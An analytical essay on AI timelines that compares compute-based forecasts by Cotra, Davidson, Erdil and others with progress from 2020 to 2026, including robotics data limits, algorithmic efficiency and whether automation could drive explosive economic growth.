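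Horizon length is a poor guide to how hard physical work is to automate. Folding a shirt takes a few seconds, and Cotra listed folding, gluing and painting among the factory jobs that short-horizon networks could probably do, although conventional robots can't handle the small variations between items. By her formula, these tasks are among those that need the least compute to learn. But people have never had a reason to record the force in their fingertips, so there is no dataset of it comparable to the internet.

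The range of situations is also very large. If an engineer divides the movement of each joint into ten positions, an arm with seven joints has 10⁷ possible poses and a pair of arms has 10¹⁴, not counting the objects they might handle. Most of these poses are useless, and a good learning method would ignore them, but even a large collection of recordings leaves out much of this range.

Robots could gather the data themselves. To match AlphaStar's 320,000 years of experience, 320,000 robots would have to run continuously for a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an advanced industrial robot at $100,000, so the robots would cost $32 billion, about a third of what the world spent on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Repairs, supervision and ruined materials would add to the cost, but a determined company or government could afford it, so the amount of data needed seems unlikely by itself to delay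 robotics for decades.

Varied data would be harder to buy. Warehouse robots sorting identical boxes would produce a lot of data, but only about that task. To gain useful experience of plumbing or nursing, robots need access to real homes and patients, where mistakes can injure people or damage property. They also can't speed up a real leak or fall to practise responding to it more quickly. Simulation avoids both problems if it represents friction, soft materials and human behaviour well enough, but engineers need real measurements to build it and find its errors.

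Deployment is another source of data, because robots that do the easier work can collect experience relevant to the rest. This could narrow the gap between partial and full automation. It also limits how fast automation can proceed, because the data arrives only after firms have bought and installed robots, and a longer training run can't make that happen sooner.

### A learning method that needs less data

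People learn a new job from far less experience than current AI systems need, so scarce data might stop mattering if AI could learn as efficiently. Forethought bases most of its argument on this possibility. It expects AI to take over AI research first, using data that the laboratories already have or can collect from their own staff. AI would then rapidly improve its own software without needing many more chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. One result would be a way for AI to learn at least as efficiently as people.

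Forethought argues that a method developed on computer tasks could also work in a factory, because learning methods transfer well even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero can train networks to master both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, but people can also learn string theory.

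These examples support the claim that one method can work in many fields, but they don't show that it would need little data in each. AlphaZero learned each game by playing millions of games against itself, which was possible because the rules of chess and Go fit in a short program. Forethought also concedes that nobody is sure how much less training data language models need than they used to. It points to other ways models could learn from less data, including getting better at learning from material they read while working, which already takes far fewer examples than training.

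Collecting data on how people do their jobs might be quick. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. That is a thousandth of what AlphaStar needed to learn one video game, so the plan would work only after a very large gain in learning efficiency. Even then, the videos would not capture touch. For skills specific to one position, the AI would have to follow the only person who has them, as an apprentice does.

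Firms may also refuse to hand over their data, since an AI company could use it to serve their competitors. Companies that sell AI to businesses currently promise not to train on customers' data. Forethought expects this resistance to weaken, because AI companies could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a separate model that only that firm can use. A separate model would protect the firm's advantage but learn more slowly than one trained on every firm's data. Once one firm in a competitive industry had automated its work, the others would find it hard to keep refusing to share their data. Forethought guesses that in such industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion. Hospitals, schools and government offices face less competitive pressure.

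All of this depends on AI research being automated well before most other work. Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. It also notes that some algorithmic advances work better in larger training runs. If training compute hardly grew, algorithms would improve more slowly, which "could very plausibly block" the explosion. Without the explosion, the new learning method might take longer to develop, and AI would have to gather data one occupation at a time.

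### Erdil's case for longer timelines

In April 2025, Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it takes ten years or less. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because it involves much more than writing code and reasoning about results. He also thinks faster progress requires more experimental compute and real-world data, which an economy already broadly automated by AI could supply but millions of simulated researchers in one data centre could not. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

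Erdil based his date mostly on revenue. If Nvidia's sales kept growing at their earlier exponential rate, they would reach the $20 trillion value of remote work in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. At the time, Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion a quarter since early 2023.

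Nvidia's revenue has since risen much faster. It reached $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year before, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). Annualized, this is an increase of nearly $200 billion in a year, compared with $80 billion on the steady trend. Another six years of doubling would take annual revenue past $20 trillion. One fast year is weak evidence that the next six will be like it, but the slowdown that Erdil relied on had not begun.

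Erdil's other argument concerns the compute needed to run AI. He expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to shrink as it moves to tasks that suit the human brain. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research did in 2025. He therefore expects that AI will at first need at least as much compute as the brains it replaces. If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, all of them together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. In late 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. If the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing and chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, it will have about 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years.

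That level is 4.4 OOMs above 2024's, about the size of Davidson's gap, but this measures the hardware needed to run AI, not the training needed to make it capable. The date is also sensitive to rough choices. The figure of 10²⁶ is already ten times the total for all the world's brains, and only a minority of them do remote work. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu used in 2023, removing that factor of ten would make the date about eight years earlier, while assuming that AI needs ten times as much compute as a brain would delay it by the same amount.

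Erdil's timeline for faster growth is less clear. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after his median for automating remote work. This is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which he expects broad automation to raise growth sharply. He may have changed his mind between the two, or the summary may have omitted a qualification.

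The 2025 essay is compatible with the 2023 paper, in which Erdil and Besiroglu thought that full automation would follow the first noticeable economic effects within 30 to 40 years at most. They also warned that the world's hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The essay gives more weight to such limits and to real-world data, but it does not estimate how much data the remaining tasks require or claim that they need many orders of magnitude more training compute. Erdil could therefore expect a transition of two decades and still believe that the gap in training compute is small.

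## The forecasts against the record of 2020 to 2026

Cotra and Davidson both underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, mainly because algorithms improved faster than they expected. Faster growth brings their forecast dates forward and shortens the time it takes to cross a gap of any given size, but it doesn't change the size of the gap. Estimating that size requires knowing how much work AI can do at each level of compute, and there is much less evidence about this than about compute growth.

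### Growth in effective compute

In 2025 John Crox put newer measurements from Epoch AI into Davidson's model. Scott Alexander later used Crox's comparison in his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten Podcast. According to Crox, effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, compared with an original forecast of 2.5-fold. Alexander puts the growth at 10.7-fold a year and the same forecast at 3.6-fold.

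The table recomputes the forecasts from Cotra's and Davidson's own assumptions.

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra, 2019–2025 | Cotra, 2025–2030 | Davidson | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | left out | left out | left out | about 1.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3 |
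| Effective compute | 5.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 10.7 to 12 |

Cotra's budgets rise from $1 million in 2019 to $1 billion in 2025 and then grow much more slowly. Over the whole period to 2030, her effective compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, which is the figure Alexander gives. Crox's figure of 2.5-fold is the rate in Davidson's forecast, so the two figures mostly refer to different forecasts. However, Alexander also gives 3.6 as the observed growth in physical compute, and one of his two uses of the number may be a mistake.

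Alexander's comparison also lists the length of training runs, which Cotra and Davidson ignored. The table's figure for longer runs, about 1.3, is the yearly growth in physical compute, about 4.6-fold, divided by the factor of 3.5 from spending and cheaper chips. Crox's total is a little lower than the product of the rows because he used the low end of the range for physical compute.

Cotra's forecast of physical compute was close. Her assumptions imply that the largest run of 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶. This was partly luck. She later found that she had overestimated the price of computation, but her budget was probably too high as well, which would have offset that error. She underestimated algorithmic progress much more. She expected about a threefold gain over five years, and at the observed rate the gain was 243-fold, an error of almost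 2 OOMs, or half the width of Davidson's gap.

Growth in physical compute may now be slowing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in the surge of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of new chips has to double every year, which can't go on for long. Laboratories could sustain the growth somewhat longer by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. By one estimate, OpenAI spent only 10% of its research compute on final runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments. Moving all of it to final runs would increase their compute tenfold, enough for a little over three years of doubling, but would leave nothing for experiments.

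### Why Cotra's algorithmic forecast was too low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her chief source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. It measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, and implied that algorithmic efficiency improved 1.7-fold a year. She reduced this to about 1.3-fold, partly because transformative AI might require separate progress in vision, language and movement. In orders of magnitude, her reduction accounts for about a third of the gap between her estimate and the threefold rate, and the rest comes from the study's own rate being below threefold.

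Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found the obvious improvements. Progress on harder tasks was faster. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the benchmark may also have missed improvements that save a lot of compute only in large training runs, because matching a 2012 result takes little compute.

Alexander thinks correcting this one input would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. Her price and spending assumptions support this. The table shows the year in which a developer could afford her median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, with everything else unchanged.

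| Algorithmic progress per year | Median requirement affordable |
|---|---|
| 1.26-fold, as she assumed | about 2047 |
| 1.5-fold | about 2041 |
| 3-fold | about 2032 |
| 10-fold | about 2027 |

However, a correction made in hindsight may make the method look better than it was. In 2020 a median of 2032 would have looked extreme, and a forecaster who got that answer might have changed another assumption. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made a criticism that doesn't depend on hindsight. Cotra had entered the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices as single fixed values, although she was very uncertain about both. Her model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

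### Disputes about algorithmic progress

The threefold rate is disputed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for text prediction in small training runs, to tenfold a year, for everything developers do to improve a model. As a simple benchmark, they note that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

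The low figure comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. They trained small transformers, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and removed one modern improvement at a time to measure how much more compute the model needed without it. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes made the modern design 7.9 times as efficient as their older LSTM network, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

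The move from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data were different, because they saved more compute as training runs got larger. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct up to 2023. The researchers had to extrapolate from models thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, so the exact share is doubtful. But if the pattern is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas came from applying two old ones at larger scale.

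Other evidence points to faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale, estimates algorithmic gains of fourfold to fivefold a year from comparisons with two generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The intervals are wide, from 1 to 10 for one comparison and from 2 to 10 for the other. The method assumes that a new algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

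Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI system's ability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. When A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute grows. If this is even partly true, the two trends that multiply to give the observed 12-fold growth aren't independent, and a slowdown in spending would slow both. They also consider the opposite reading, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were working on large runs, and might have found different ones with fixed budgets.

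### Rerunning Davidson's model

Crox changed two things in Davidson's model. He first raised the growth rates to match Epoch AI's measurements. For software, he kept Davidson's returns to research and assumed that research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, which gives the observed threefold annual progress (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). Raising the growth rates moved the model's forecast of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034.

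He then changed the starting point. He judged that AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. He estimated their effective training compute at around 10²⁷ FLOP, relative to 2022 algorithms. Davidson's central assumptions put 2 OOMs between 1% and 20% automation and 4 more between 20% and 100%. Going from 1% to 2.5% covers about 0.6 of those 6 OOMs. The remaining 5.4 put full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

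With both changes, the model gives a date of late 2028. Crox's central scenario, which allows for slower growth in spending, reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028. His headline date of about 2030 is the mean across the central scenario, an aggressive scenario, and a conservative scenario that runs to 2035.

The second change lowers the requirement for AGI by 3.7 OOMs, but Crox had no new evidence about the hardest tasks. He kept the distance from 1% to 100% at 6 OOMs and moved the whole curve down until it fitted the AI of 2024. He could instead have kept the AGI requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP and stretched the curve to fit.

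| | AGI requirement lowered | AGI requirement kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of tasks | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 20% of tasks | 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 100% of tasks | 2.5 × 10³² FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
| Gap from 20% to 100% | 4 OOMs | 7.6 OOMs |
| Years to cross at 12-fold growth | 3.7 | 7.0 |

AI's early success at research tasks fits a lower AGI requirement and a wider gap equally well. A gap of 7.6 OOMs is large but still below the 8 that Davidson said would not surprise him. Choosing between the two explanations requires a reason to trust one of his estimates more than the other. The biological anchors behind his 10³⁶ FLOP requirement are weak enough that lowering it is reasonable, but the basis for his 4-OOM gap is weak too.

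The estimate of 2.5% is also a judgement. As a rough check, Crox considered what AI researchers would pay for help with their core work. Someone who earns $500,000 a year and would pay $500 a month values the help at about 1% of their salary. An error in this estimate matters less than an error in the gap. If the true share in 2024 was 10%, the AGI requirement falls by another 0.9 OOMs, which is less than a year of growth.

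In his aggressive scenario, with a gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation and no slowdown, AI would automate all tasks by the end of 2026. That now looks wrong, because in November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. In his central scenario, AI would automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. That forecast is harder to judge.

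### AI speeding up its own research

Most of the growth so far has come from larger budgets and more researchers. Davidson expected AI to contribute increasingly to further improvements, and by 2026 there was some evidence of how strong this feedback had become.

Cunningham and colleagues asked when it would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition is a product of three quantities:

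return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, so the last quantity is 6.5 in natural logarithms (15 ÷ 2.3). The first is about 1, because algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled. The middle quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must make research at least 15% more productive.

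Nobody has measured the middle quantity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% a point. Reaching the required 15% a point would have taken about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2% to 4% a point.

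The comparison depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, it rises to about 42%. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. Two of the paper's economists say in the same note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

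Spending offers another way to estimate the missing quantity. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI for research indicates how much that AI contributes. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by a factor for how much improving AI is worth relative to running more copies of it, which older estimates put at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, running AI would have to take at least half of the research budget for the feedback to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would barely be enough.

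Nobody outside the laboratories knows the current share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported that the part of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. A company chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 in late August, which would be $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. If the AI is worth what the company spends on it, Crox's salary check would put its value at 30% of a researcher's pay instead of 1%.

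AI's results with this compute have been less impressive so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that picks the apples on the low branches and leaves the rest to people. METR tested something similar using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times as fast over 82 improvements. According to the news site The Decoder, METR estimated that a further 1% gain took a person about 16 hours and cost $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay for a gain of about 4% at human rates, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the models started from a program that people had already optimized heavily.

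Even a real acceleration could stop early, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute then falls by just under half, and further improvements to that stage would save almost nothing.

They also separate the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Better algorithms might quickly produce systems that excel at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, while progress in other work continues at its old pace. Davidson's model can't represent this well, because it treats every gain in effective compute as movement along a single curve towards full automation. Such an acceleration would add many OOMs without bringing the last tasks much closer, so the gap would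 be very large when measured in effective compute.

### How much work AI could do in 2026

Davidson's gap starts at 20% of cognitive tasks. With default settings, the published version of his model doesn't reach even 1% until around 2029. AI has probably reached 1% already, though each way of checking this measures something slightly different from his definition.

The closest benchmark is the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder reports that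 the test has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, so 16.1% is about 39 projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved that score, nearly twice Opus 4.8's 8.3%.

A score of 16.1% doesn't mean that AI can do 16.1% of cognitive tasks, because Davidson counts small steps, whereas a project fails if any important part of it is poor. If a project had ten independent steps and AI did each one well 83% of the time, it would complete only 16% of projects. The index understates what AI can do in this respect, but overstates it in another, because freelance projects come with clear instructions and need little knowledge of the client's business. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two other tests of office work, GDPval and APEX-Agents, and concluded that the tasks in all three are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over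 whole occupations.

Scores on more routine work are much higher. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, at about 40 minutes per task.

Surveys of firms suggest a far smaller effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years. If every firm in the world gained 0.8%, world output would rise by about $0.8 trillion. By Davidson's yardstick of $0.5 trillion a year for each 1% of cognitive tasks, that corresponds to 1.6% of cognitive tasks.

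Revenue gives a similar order of magnitude. AI companies would need sales of $500 billion a year to reach 1% on revenue alone. Nvidia's sales were running at about $385 billion a year in mid-2026, but they are a poor measure of what AI earned because buyers paid for the chips in the hope of future income.

Revenue probably understates ability by a wide margin. If AI does for $1 what a person used to do for $20, the seller receives a twentieth of the task's value by Davidson's yardstick. Consumers keep much of the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and the total was well above what the companies earned. Many firms also haven't yet reorganized their work to use AI, though Davidson's "readily" doesn't require that they have. However, some revenue overstates ability because it comes from experiments that firms will abandon,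 or from work that nobody would have paid a person to do in 2020.

The evidence indicates that AI could perform more than 1% of cognitive tasks in 2026 and probably less than 20%, but it is hard to be more precise. An estimate near 20% would mean that firms are forgoing something like $10 trillion a year. That is possible, since AI's best scores doubled within months, but it doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's failure to find a model it would employ.

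### What uneven success suggests about the gap

The same generation of AI completes most computer-use tasks and about a sixth of freelance projects, but does no entire job to an employer's satisfaction. This looks like evidence for a wide gap between partial and full automation, since tasks that differ so much in difficulty for AI might also differ a lot in the compute they need.

The inference depends on how quickly success rises with compute. A success rate of 16.1% is odds of about 0.19 to 1, and 72.6% is odds of about 2.6 to 1, a 14-fold difference. If a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplied the odds of success by ten, the two kinds of task would be 1.1 OOMs apart. If it only doubled the odds, they would be 3.8 OOMs apart. The scores fit either assumption, and they come from different models, which weakens the inference further.

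The rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% of tasks in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 gives a different estimate of the gap. On the curve in Davidson's published code, that rise takes about 35% as many OOMs of effective compute as going from 20% to 100%. At recent rates, effective compute would have grown by 0.9 to 1.3 OOMs over those months, depending on how fast algorithms improved. Dividing by 0.35 gives a gap of 2.5 to 3.7 OOMs, less than Davidson's 4.

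This is weak evidence for a modest gap. The July results also relied on better software for running the models, so the improvement wasn't all due to training compute. Davidson had little evidence for the lower part of his curve, and the index leaves out the kinds of work that may be hardest for AI. The 2025 and 2026 scores would be the same even if a few occupations needed 5 OOMs more compute than everything else.

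Measuring the gap properly would require testing models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute on a sample of tasks that represents the whole economy. Neither the set of models nor the sample of tasks exists. Developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, and even less about how performance improves with more reinforcement learning. The available benchmarks consist of tasks that somebody could write down and grade, which excludes much of what managers, nurses and teachers do. On a task where every model scores zero, even a perfect experiment would give only a lower limit on the compute required.

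## Whether the gap is small enough for explosive growth

Nobody has measured the gap, but we can calculate how wide it would have to be to keep economic growth moderate. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth (30% a year or more), one of which was that automation would be slow. On this view, tasks differ enormously in the compute and data AI needs to do them, so AI would take over the easy ones early and the hardest ones many decades later. Even if full automation eventually made world output 10,000 times larger, the increase would take too long for growth to become explosive.

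They replied first that inside-view studies "do not usually support such large gaps". The largest plausible gap in training compute that such studies had suggested was about 10 orders of magnitude, and they thought AI would take at most 30 to 40 years to cross it. They also replied that the last tasks to be automated matter most, because output depends on all tasks together. Growth would then start slowly and become very fast as automation neared completion.

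Erdil and Besiroglu judged it "unlikely" that slow automation would block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10% to 33%. They found this objection more convincing than most others, and conceded that general-purpose robotics could require many orders of magnitude more compute. They also left open whether robots able to do most physical jobs would cost more than the computers controlling them.

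### How long 10 OOMs would take

The table applies several growth rates to a gap of this size.

| Growth in effective compute | OOMs a year | Years to cross 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold a year, about the recent rate | 1.08 | 9 |
| 2.5-fold a year, the rate in Davidson's forecast | 0.40 | 25 |
| 2.2-fold a year | 0.33 | 30 |
| 1.8-fold a year | 0.25 | 40 |

At the recent rate, AI would cross even this very wide gap in about nine years. The crossing would take 30 to 40 years only if the number of orders of magnitude gained each year fell to between a quarter and a third of its recent level.

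The economy's growth rate during the crossing would depend on how much full automation raises output. The next table assumes output grows by the same percentage every year.

| Length of the transition | Yearly growth if output rises 100-fold | Yearly growth if output rises 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 58% | 151% |
| 20 years | 26% | 58% |
| 30 years | 17% | 36% |
| 40 years | 12% | 26% |
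| 80 years | 6% | 12% |

Erdil and Besiroglu illustrated the objection with a 10,000-fold increase over 80 years, and the table shows that growth would then stay well below 30% a year. The same increase would produce growth of at least 30% if the transition took about 35 years or less, so only part of their slowest case, 30 to 40 years, reaches the threshold. Adding 3% a year of ordinary growth would raise the limit to almost 40 years, and most of that range would then count as explosive.

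If output rises only 100-fold, however, the limit falls to less than 18 years. Effective compute would then have to grow by 0.57 OOMs a year, or nearly fourfold, to cross 10 OOMs. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same report, says a surge in growth is particularly likely if automation takes less than about ten years. The first reply is therefore much weaker if AI raises output only 100-fold in total.

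### What the cited studies cover

Erdil and Besiroglu cite Cotra and Davidson for the claim that large gaps lack support, but neither estimated the gap between AI's first noticeable effect and automation of the whole economy. Cotra did not estimate a gap, and Davidson's estimate of 1 to 8 orders of magnitude covers only the gap between automating 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks.

Davidson's range becomes 1.5 to 12 OOMs, with a best guess of 6, if it is extended back to the first tasks, as the curve in his published code does. Adding physical work either leaves the endpoint where it is or moves it further away. A gap of 10 OOMs is therefore within the range his work allows, though above his best guess. Erdil and Besiroglu don't identify the study that suggested 10 OOMs. The later model *GATE* allows gaps of up to 12 OOMs, measured from the point where AI starts to add to existing automation.

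The simulated times offer more support for their view. In the slowest 1% of Davidson's runs, AI takes at least 28 years to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. This makes it look very unlikely that the transition would take 80 years, but it isn't strong evidence that automating everything would take at most 40. His simulation leaves out physical tasks, data shortages and deployment delays, all of which could lengthen the slowest cases.

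### Why growth might come late and fast

The second reply doesn't require a small gap. It relies on the last bottlenecks holding output back much more than the first ones did.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of production function as Davidson, but in one example they set ρ to −1, so tasks are poorer substitutes for each other than in his model. With unlimited AI labour, output then rises by a factor of

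1/f²

where f is the share of tasks that people still do. Suppose that AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year for a century.

| Years elapsed | Tasks left to people | Output relative to the start | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 50% | 4 | 4% |
| 80 | 20% | 25 | 11% |
| 90 | 10% | 100 | 23% |
| 95 | 5% | 400 | 56% |

When people go from doing 100 tasks to 99, each remaining task gets about 1% more labour, but when they go from five to four, each gets 25% more. Growth first exceeds 30% in the 93rd year. A chart by Erdil and Besiroglu shows the same pattern for several values of ρ. The more strongly tasks depend on each other, the more of the growth comes at the end.

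The example relies on AI being able to do unlimited amounts of work. Their chart instead assumes that full automation raises output 100-fold. To include such a limit, let M be how many times as much of each task AI can do as people did at the start. With ρ = −1, the formula becomes

output relative to the start = 1 ÷ [(1 − f)/M + f²]

Setting M to 100 makes the final increase 100-fold. If AI still takes over 1% of tasks a year, growth never exceeds about 11%, because abundant AI labour reaches its own limit before the last human tasks are automated. Explosive growth requires faster automation. The table gives the longest transition in which growth reaches 30% in at least one year.

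| Total increase in output | If output grows at an even rate | If AI automates tasks at an even rate, with ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9 years | 12 years |
| 100-fold | 18 years | 38 years |
| 10,000-fold | 35 years | about 380 years |

So for a 100-fold increase, dependence between tasks roughly doubles how long the transition can take while still allowing explosive growth. This longer limit covers most of the 30-to-40-year range. The second reply therefore makes up for much of the weakness in the first, provided AI can eventually do at least 100 times as much work as people do now.

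It also assumes that AI keeps automating tasks at a steady rate. The original objection is that the hardest tasks might take disproportionately more compute, which would slow automation just as each task became most valuable. Suppose AI can do unlimited work, but the share of tasks left to people halves only every ten years. Output then rises fourfold every decade, or 15% a year, with no late surge. Growth of 30% a year would require that share to halve about every five years.

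Slow automation could also delay explosive growth until after AI has taken over the last task, when firms could expand the workforce by building more AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing hardware equivalent to one human worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, reinvesting about a fifth of output would be enough for growth above 30% a year in a simple model without technological progress. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation as they assume, the hardware would cost $150,000, and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But if the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, it falls about 4,000-fold during a 30-year transition from partial to full automation. By then, robots, energy and raw materials would probably matter more than the price of computation.

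### A long tail of difficult tasks

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests the objection more directly by modifying Davidson's model so that a chosen share of tasks needs up to 9 additional OOMs of training compute. The table gives some of the results.

| Additional compute for the hardest tasks | Share of tasks affected | Peak growth of world output | Years from 10% growth to full automation |
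|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 109% | 5 |
| 6 OOMs | 30% | 35% | 12 |
| 9 OOMs | 10% | 60% | 15 |
| 9 OOMs | 30% | 35% | 24 |
| 9 OOMs | 50% | 37% | 41 |

Growth exceeds 30% in every case, including the one where full automation takes 41 years. When the hard tasks are few but need far more compute, growth can peak before AI can do them. Automating most of the work then produces the largest surge, and the remaining tasks later limit growth.

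Another version of the model stops automation permanently at a chosen share of tasks. Peak growth is 44% if AI can do at most 80% of tasks, and 23% if it can do at most 60%. The minimum share needed for explosive growth in this model is therefore somewhere between 60% and 80%, and the explosive growth lasts only until the tasks left to humans limit it too much.

These results support Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion even if the gap is much wider than they expected. However, the results depend on Davidson's assumption that firms put AI to work as soon as it is capable. His central value of ρ, −0.5, also makes tasks easier to substitute for one another than some economists believe.

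### Why economists expect slower growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the main case for tighter bottlenecks. They call tasks "weak links" because total output depends most on the scarcest ones, and they use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 (ρ = −2.3). If the whole economy in their model keeps automating work at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If it automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only when AI takes over the last weak links.

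Jones and Tonetti therefore agree with Erdil and Besiroglu that the largest gains come at the end, but they disagree about how long it takes to get there. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over "the vast majority of the weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones expects this even though he accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

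One example shows how much the assumptions about bottlenecks matter. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI can do unlimited amounts of the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP. With their elasticity of 0.3 and the labour in every other task unchanged, output rises by less than a fifth. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, output would rise by about 48%. With the same move and an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1), output would double.

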